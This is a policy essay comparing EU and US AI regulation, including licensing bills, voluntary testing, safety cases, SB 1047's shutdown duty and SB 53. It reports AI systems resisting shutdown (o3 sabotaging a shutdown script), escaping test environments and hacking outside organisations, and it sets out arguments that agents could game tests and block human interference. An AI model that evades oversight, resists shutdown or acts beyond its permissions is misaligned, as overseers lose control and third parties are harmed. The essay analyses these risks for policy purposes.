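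The AI Office has had strong enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers to demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures, and fine a provider. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

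The office used the first of these powers quickly. It sent its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra ones for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) called this threat new in connection with specific incidents.

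The spokesman was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned about it from a company blog post. When the enforcement powers began a few days later, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

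The Commission can evaluate a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but it has no duty to do so, and the provider needs no certificate. The Act therefore sets stricter conditions for releasing the X-ray program than for releasing the most powerful language model in the world. Someone who uses that model in a high-risk product must follow the rules for high-risk systems, but those rules cover the product and do little about a model that escapes during a test.

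### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified a system by its intended purpose, and a language model that can write poems, screen job applicants and explain chemistry doesn't have one. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked lawmakers that summer to extend the Act to such systems. It argued that otherwise the duties would fall on small companies that adapted a model, while the large developer that understood it best would have none.

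Governments moved in the opposite direction at first. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed a text that mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exempt them. France reversed this in 2022, and that December the governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk rules to these systems, with the details to follow. OpenAI lobbied against treating them as high-risk, as *Time* reported in 2023 from documents it had obtained. The company argued that a model like GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes.

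ChatGPT had come out a week before the governments reached that agreement. The European Parliament responded in June 2023 with separate duties for what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy nearly removed the binding rules in November 2023, when they proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. European developers, above all Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had warned that strict rules would hold them back. FLI campaigned against the proposal. The final deal in December set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those above the threshold.

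FLI got the coverage it had asked for, but the result shouldn't be credited to FLI. It had pressed the point for over a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the Parliament wrote its detailed rules only afterwards. The Act also stops well short of what FLI wanted by then. *Policymaking in the Pause*, which FLI published three weeks after its open letter calling for a six-month halt to the largest AI experiments, recommended that accredited outside auditors certify powerful systems before deployment. It suggested modelling the certificates on the EU's conformity assessments. It also recommended making access to large amounts of computing power depend on a risk assessment.

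None of this appears in *Life 3.0*, where Tegmark left open even whether AI research should be regulated. The Future of Life Institute has remained involved in the details of the law, and its latest submissions include *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

### Licensing bills in Congress

Licensing AI had its strongest support in the United States in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, but it never became law.

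Senator Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced a narrower bill in December 2024. An office in the Commerce Department would have reviewed whether the most powerful models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, and would have had the power to stop their release. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Hawley and Blumenthal came back in 2025 with S. 2938, which would require developers to submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Energy Department. A company that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because developers would have to take part in the testing but would not have to pass. In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks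 rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly about existential risks from their products. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump called the danger a hoax and Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that companies could regulate themselves. Johnson thought a moratorium would give China the lead.

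Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from Reuters before anyone had published the bill's text. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

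*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under consideration by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | A licence |
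| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, with a power to block |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards, but a power to block |

Schiff's bill is the closest to what Russell asked the Senate for in 2023. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act stronger overall, partly because it would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. A rule that covers only sales, like Russell's template scheme, would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a company's own test environment. But most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect only after 18 months. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

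### Voluntary testing

In 2026 the federal government adopted testing before release, but only for companies that agree to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements made in 2024. On 5 May it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Its evaluators can examine the models for national security risks, including in classified settings.

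President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that built on these agreements. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners, as explained in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

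According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order sets no mandatory tests, gives the government no veto, and leaves companies to decide when to release a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless describe Schiff's licensing bill as formalising the administration's current approach. If companies do wait for the government's approval, they do so because they want good relations with it, and a company that stopped waiting would break no law.

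In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that promises independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball calls the arrangement self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The audits could produce useful evidence for a later law, but the accord is not legally binding.

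### Systems that nobody can safely test

All these schemes rely on tests, as drug regulation does. Unlike a drug, a sufficiently capable AI might behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article that Russell co-wrote, addresses this problem for long-term planning agents, which compare plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. If people might interfere with the goal, a plan that prevents them from interfering can score higher than one that doesn't. An agent able to recognise a test could also score higher by behaving well until the test is over, which would make the test uninformative. Testers could try to make the test indistinguishable from reality, but this would be dangerous because they would have to give the agent a real opportunity to escape their control.

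Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let anyone build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Testing can't safely identify these agents, so regulators would have to judge a system by the resources used to build it, such as computing power, and control access to those resources. Developers would also have to report on systems that someone could easily turn into such an agent.

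This proposal is stricter than a licence, because a developer could not earn permission by passing an examination. It also does not have to wait for a theory of safe AI, as Russell's recommendations did in 2019. Its weak point is the boundary between banned and permitted systems. Companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and computing power is a crude measure of what they can do, especially as training methods improve. A regulator might miss the first dangerous system if the limit were high, but a low limit would ban useful products.

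No legislature has adopted the ban. The SAFE AI Act would go some way towards it by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how many resources the company uses to develop them.

### Safety cases

For systems that people can test, some researchers propose a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lies between a trial and a proof. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator has to accept the operator's argument before the platform may operate.

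In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer might argue that a model is safe. The simplest claim is that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable, the developer could argue that monitoring and other controls would stop it, or that it would behave safely without them. Each claim is harder to support than the one before. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) draws on older safety engineering to propose a method for building such arguments.

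A safety case would not need Russell's theorems, though it could use a proof about part of a system. But a bad safety case is easy to write. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the hazard, and the official review found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company that has spent a billion dollars on a model will be under similar pressure to conclude that the model can be released.

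Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice write reports that are close to safety cases. But a company can go ahead without the AI Office accepting its argument, whereas an oil platform's operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case first.

### The case against licences

Cost is the most common objection to licensing, but it is the weakest one for the largest models. The Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those sums matter to the company in Lyon but are trivial for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training one model. Serious tests of such a model would cost far more, however. Delay could cost the developer more than the tests if a competitor released its model first, but a rule that covered every competitor would reduce that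 problem.

The objection is much stronger against Russell's original scheme. His template would apply to various kinds of applications, and potentially to a student's first phone app. He expected vendors to reuse templates, so most developers wouldn't have to prove anything themselves, but they would still need someone else to have proved a template that fitted their product.

Critics also worry that licences would protect the companies that already lead the field. When Altman asked for licensing, many developers of open models suspected him of trying to keep them out. A high computing threshold would exempt most small companies if the rule ignored minor changes to existing models. It would help organisations that release powerful models openly less. They can't easily recall a model once others have copied it, so a regulator might reasonably refuse them permission more often, which would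 make the market more concentrated.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of American drug regulation, and Carson Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would fit the most advanced models well. A drug is a defined product with a defined use, whereas a model changes with updates and can have millions of uses. Regulators also know too little about the possible harms to say what a trial should measure. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better tests and experience with other rules could make drug-style approval more workable.

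Russell himself raised this objection in 2019, and it remains the most serious. If officials have to approve or refuse a model without a clear standard, they may approve everything or let politics decide. The right to go to court in the Senate negotiators' draft would help a company that the government had treated unfairly, but judges would need a standard too. Advocates of licensing can reply that uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the decision entirely to the developer, which has the most to gain from a release. They can also propose starting with tests for specific dangers, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and requiring a safety case for the others. A licence on those terms would be defensible for the few largest developers, but not for all software.

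Another objection is that criminals and hostile states will ignore the rules. Russell answers on page 253 that we have laws against murder even though people often break them. This reply works for a person who builds a dangerous system in secret, but it doesn't fully answer Speaker Johnson's worry about China, which could gain from American restrictions without breaking any American law. A licence required only for release would let American companies continue their research, so it would slow them less than limits on development like those in the SAFE AI Act.

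### The grades

| Idea | EU | US states |
|---|---|---|
| Software must fit a proven template before sale | Enacted in part | Never tried |

The EU's grade is generous. From December 2027, the AI Act will require systems to meet set requirements before they can be sold, but only if they are high-risk. This is half of Russell's scheme, since the Act doesn't require a proof. The Act's rules for general-purpose models are already in force, but they don't count towards the grade because they don't make a sale depend on meeting a design standard.

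No state has considered a bill that would require templates proven to be safe. The closest bill was the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, which Clyde Vanel introduced in the New York Assembly in 2023. It would have required licences for high-risk systems but not proofs of safety, and it never came to a vote. California's bill SB 1047 and two later laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, rely on developers' own safety plans and don't require licences.

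## California's SB 1047 and the power to switch a model off

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the closest any American legislature has come to binding oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Both houses passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Companies would have had to test their largest models, keep the ability to shut them down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. None of the federal licensing bills has passed either house of Congress. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in 2025, but without a shutdown requirement, and the chapter amendments removed the ban.

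A California law would also have reached much of the industry, since by Newsom's count 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state.

### Why a machine might leave its switch alone

Russell rejects the idea that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligent system (*Human Compatible*, pp. 160–161). A machine with a fixed objective will fail at it if someone turns the power off, so a sufficiently intelligent one will take steps to prevent that, even if survival isn't part of that objective. Machines built the way Russell proposes would instead "allow themselves to be switched off" (p. 247).

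He illustrates his alternative, a machine that is uncertain about what people want, with a robot called Robbie that can book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie doesn't know how much she will like the hotel. It puts the value to her anywhere between −40 and +60, with every value equally likely, and it has three options:

- Booking at once is worth +10, the average of that range.
- Dropping the plan is worth 0.
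- Robbie can also explain the plan and let Harriet decide. There is a 40 percent chance that she dislikes it and switches Robbie off, which is worth 0. There is a 60 percent chance that she lets it go ahead, and the average value is then +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or +18.

Robbie the robot does best by letting Harriet decide whether to switch it off, because it learns from her choice. Russell reports a proof that this holds generally, as long as the robot isn't certain that it is about to do what she would do.

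Russell discusses several limits of this result. The less sensibly Harriet behaves, the less reason Robbie has to obey her. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. A robot that becomes certain about her preferences stops asking, which is dangerous if it is wrong. Ordering the robot not to disable its switch doesn't help either, because it could obey the order and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas.

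SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. It would not have required the models themselves to accept shutdown, which is what Russell wanted. A company could have complied even if its model resisted being switched off, as long as the company's controls could overcome that resistance.

Models have already resisted shutdown in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave language models a series of maths problems, warned them that a script would shut down the computer before they finished, and told them to let this happen. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could produce this behaviour even if the model doesn't value its own survival. Russell gives a similar explanation.

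### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that trained such a model further on additional data (fine-tuning) took on a developer's duties only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the computing thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation.

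The bill was about "critical harms", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

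A harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

### What a developer had to do

Most of the duties would have applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown and explain how the company would test for critical harms, including those that might follow if someone modified the model later. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company would have published a redacted copy and shown the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

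Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, and could use it internally only to train and evaluate it or to comply with the law. An AI company would therefore have had to do the assessment before letting its own engineers write code with an unreleased model.

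From 2026, an independent auditor would also have checked compliance every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement about the remaining risks. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Incidents included theft of the model and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if they demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in an internal test, so the bar on use and release would not have applied to it, but the security and shutdown duties would have. The reporting duty probably would have applied too, in which case California's authorities could have learned of the attack before the company published a blog post about it.

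SB 1047 would have protected employees from retaliation for taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The protection would also have covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers. It would have applied to warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill, even if the employer had broken no law.

Only the Attorney General could sue over the safety duties. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could also award damages or order the company to stop.

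SB 1047 would not have set up a licensing system. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, open-source developers and experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The board would have approved the state's computing thresholds, audit rules and guidance, but not individual models. Developers would have decided for themselves whether a risk was reasonable, and the Attorney General could have disputed that decision in court.

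### Which copies the switch would reach

Under the bill, a full shutdown meant stopping a model's training and every copy under the developer's control. The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to cut those customers off.

| Where a copy runs | Who had to be able to stop it |
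|---|---|
| On the developer's own servers | The developer |
| On a large rented cluster, under a customer's control | The cluster's operator, if the customer used enough capacity to train a covered model |
| On the computers of someone who downloaded an open model | Nobody |
| On a thief's computers | Nobody, though the developer would normally have had to report the theft |

In 2023, Russell asked the Senate to require a proven way of terminating a system and all its copies, and a duty to use it under set conditions. SB 1047 included the first requirement, but only for copies the developer still held. Nobody knows how to terminate a copy on a stranger's computer, so the only safeguard against that case is to protect the model file or not release it.

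The bill went some way toward meeting the second request. It let the developer write the conditions for a shutdown, but required the developer to implement the protocol as written. A company that promised to switch off any model caught copying itself, and then didn't, would have broken the law. However, the bill never defined "promptly", and a developer could have written conditions so narrow that they never applied.

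### What the August amendments removed

The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analysed that April included a new state body to oversee developers. Legislators amended the bill many times after that. The last two sets of amendments, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates to 19 and 22 August, weakened it most:

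- They removed the planned oversight agency, the Frontier Model Division, and kept the smaller board.
- Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so a false statement could not lead to that criminal charge.
- The Attorney General lost the power to seek civil penalties for a safety violation before any harm or imminent threat.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, where they had previously had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause them. Courts know the new standard well from negligence law.

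The amendments also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, to protect small companies.

The loss of penalties before any harm occurred mattered most in practice. Under the final text, a developer that skipped its tests but caused no harm risked a court order, not a fine. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. After the amendments, it wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) notes that the company still found parts of the text "concerning or ambiguous".

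### Supporters and opponents

Russell, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig backed SB 1047 in a letter of August 2024. They called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation, pointing out that it required no licence or government permission and relied on companies to assess their own risks. They also complained that sandwich shops and hairdressers face more rules than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Russell had made a similar comparison with restaurant permits in his Senate testimony.

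Tegmark's Future of Life Institute also supported SB 1047, although the bill would have required much less than the certification before deployment that the institute had recommended in 2023. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it, as did Elon Musk, who in 2015 had wanted governments to have insight into AI rather than oversight of it. After the veto, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the lobbying showed that AI companies wanted to answer to nobody.

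OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance from much of Silicon Valley. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set rules on national security risks, and that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that he would also prefer a federal law but that Congress had a poor record of regulating technology. More than two years later, Congress still hasn't passed one. The threat to leave was also weak, because the bill made no exception for developers based elsewhere. A company that moved to Texas would still have been covered unless it gave up its Californian customers.

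Other critics worried about start-ups. Wiener's answer was the cost thresholds, which few start-ups would reach.

The complaint from developers of open models was more serious. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that nobody would want to build on a model that its developer might later have to delete. She was wrong about the final text, which required a developer to be able to shut down only its own copies. But before publishing a model, a company would still have had to consider what strangers might do with it after removing its safeguards, since it could never recall the model. For a sufficiently dangerous model, reasonable care might have meant not publishing it at all. The bill would therefore have affected open models, though its supporters could accept that result.

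The final text was also badly drafted on this point. It listed the modified copies that the original developer remained responsible for, but included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the list left out a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few thousand dollars. This was probably a mistake, and the developer's duty to plan for later modifications would have covered some of the gap.

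Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They argued that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes while AI was already causing other harms, and that the science of testing models was too immature to support legal duties. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, criticised the bill separately, and JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that she feared it would harm innovation.

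The argument about immature science resembles Russell's own from 2019, and SB 1047 partly avoided the problem. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered, among other things, how its protocol compared with those of companies with comparable models. A judge could have made that comparison without a theory of safe AI. The standard would have risen as the industry improved, but it would have stayed low if every company was careless.

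### The vote and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute, a site that supported the bill. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto would have required two thirds of each house. The Senate vote exceeded the 27 needed, but the Assembly vote was six short of the required 54.

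Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he gave these reasons:

- By regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, or more so.
- It took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.
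- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.
- It might hold back innovation that served the public.

Meeting Newsom's first two objections would require opposite changes, because he said the bill covered too few models but also too many uses. A legislature could meet the first by adding small models with dangerous abilities, but the broader law could burden innovation, which Newsom also wanted to avoid. The second objection is based on the idea that AI is like ordinary software, whose danger depends on its use. That idea works for a hiring program but works poorly for a model that can attack computer networks, because the model has that ability before anyone chooses a use for it.

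Newsom rejected some of the critics' arguments. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His message doesn't discuss the shutdown duty, the audits or open models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, answered the veto message line by line in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*. He wrote that the safeguards mostly required companies to have a safety policy, tell the state what it was, and follow it. According to Legal Dive, Wiener said that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers. Newsom appointed a group of academics, including Fei-Fei Li, to study the risks of leading models.

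### Is size a poor measure of danger?

The best evidence for Newsom's main reason came in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that nearly matched the leading American ones. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. The run took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. From 2027, the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but it could not have changed the $100 million cost minimum, so a model as cheap as V3 would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was.

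AI companies also consider more than a model's size. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company handles severe risks, sorts models by what they can do. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal computing thresholds.

The serious incidents of 2026, however, came from the companies the bill was aimed at. One was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level for hacking ability. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, but models like these are very likely above the bill's threshold. No small, specialised model has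 caused anything comparable.

Size has therefore been a rough but useful guide to which developers need watching first. SB 1047 used it only to decide who would have to test what their models could do, which is more defensible than treating every large model as dangerous. DeepSeek's success shows that dangerous abilities may later spread to cheap models. That is a good reason to drop the fixed cost minimum, but a weak reason to exempt the expensive models that reach those abilities first. A year later, Newsom accepted the same figure of 10^26 operations when he signed SB 53, a law based mainly on disclosure.

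### The stop button in Article 14

The EU's nearest equivalent to a shutdown duty is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, and ignore or reverse the system's decisions. They must also be able to interrupt the system "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

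The words "safe state" matter for machines that do physical work because stopping can itself be dangerous, as it would be if a surgical robot froze with an instrument inside a patient. SB 1047 contained a similar precaution, which would have required a developer to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

SB 1047, however, would have given the off switch to the company that trained the model, while Article 14 of the AI Act gives it to whoever oversees the finished system, such as a recruiter using the hiring program from Lyon. That person knows more about the case at hand, but can stop only their own use of the program, not the language model underneath it.

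This leaves a gap where Russell's worry is greatest. The Act will require a stop button on a program that ranks job applicants, which can't resist being switched off, but has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models, even those that can break out of a test environment. Providers of the most powerful models must reduce systemic risks, and a reliable shutdown system would be an obvious way to do so, but the Act doesn't specifically require one. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but only after an investigation, so the order wouldn't stop a training run as it goes wrong.

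Article 14 doesn't apply yet either, because it belongs to the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus postponed.

### Switches that companies built themselves

Some developers have since adopted measures that SB 1047 would have required. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning continues. SB 1047 would have legally required developers to have a written protocol before they started training.

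The halt system that OpenAI described on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* is the closest match to the bill's shutdown duty. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a central "Control Room" can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which occurs because the infrastructure stores permission to run for a short time before checking it again. If the Control Room itself fails, frontier research jobs stop producing output.

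The last feature is the most important, because a switch that needs a working control system is least reliable in an emergency. In September, an automatic shutdown failed at OpenAI, and a training run continued for about two and a half hours until a person stopped it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether that shutdown was prompt.

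The Control Room shows that a shutdown duty for a company's own systems was technically reasonable. It doesn't make a model willing to stop, however, and its 35-second figure applies to research jobs, while the bill also covered models that customers were already using. The bill would also have made shutdown capability a legal duty. Without it, OpenAI can relax the system next year if it proves expensive, outsiders have no right to test it, and no law specifically requires companies to build one.

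OpenAI's position has shifted somewhat since 2024. In a recent policy document, OpenAI promises to work for international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. This doesn't strictly contradict its opposition to SB 1047, because the company objected to a state making such rules. But no such international rules exist, and California's could have been in force since 2025.

### The grades

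| Idea | EU | US states |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that let people switch them off | Enacted in part | Rejected |
| No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Enacted in part | Rejected |

Russell's off-switch proposal gets a partial grade in the EU because a machine that resisted its stop button would fail Article 14 of the AI Act, but that article covers only high-risk systems and isn't in force. The states' grade is based on Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The bill asked for less than Russell did, since a developer could have complied with a model that stopped only because it couldn't prevent the shutdown, but no state has gone further.

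The ban on release comes from neither book, so its grade doesn't count towards the sixteen ideas. It is closest to Russell's 2023 testimony. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't expressly forbid them to release a model when the remaining risk is unreasonable. California now requires developers to publish a report before they release a new frontier model. They may release the model whatever risk they report, as long as the report is truthful.

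## The frontier transparency laws that passed

Russell complains in *Human Compatible* (p. 252) that software reaches billions of people "with no third-party oversight whatsoever", and he wants people to have ways of reporting problems with it. Neither he nor Tegmark proposed the kind of law that several American states adopted after the veto of SB 1047. These laws require the largest AI developers to publish their own safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state.

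California passed the first frontier transparency law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois passed a law in July 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, attributes the shift from liability towards transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047.

### Who has to comply with SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills, and Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text, which covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

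Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment cited estimates that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold.

SB 53 dropped the $100 million minimum training cost that SB 1047 would have set. It still doesn't cover a model as efficient as DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with far less computing power than the law's threshold. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

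The law deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
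- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 1047 set the damage threshold for cyberattacks at half that amount.

### What a developer must publish

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It also covers how the company uses outside assessors, protects the model file from theft, and responds to incidents, as well as the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

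The company decides what goes in its framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. But the company must follow the framework once it is public, review it at least once a year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with a justification.

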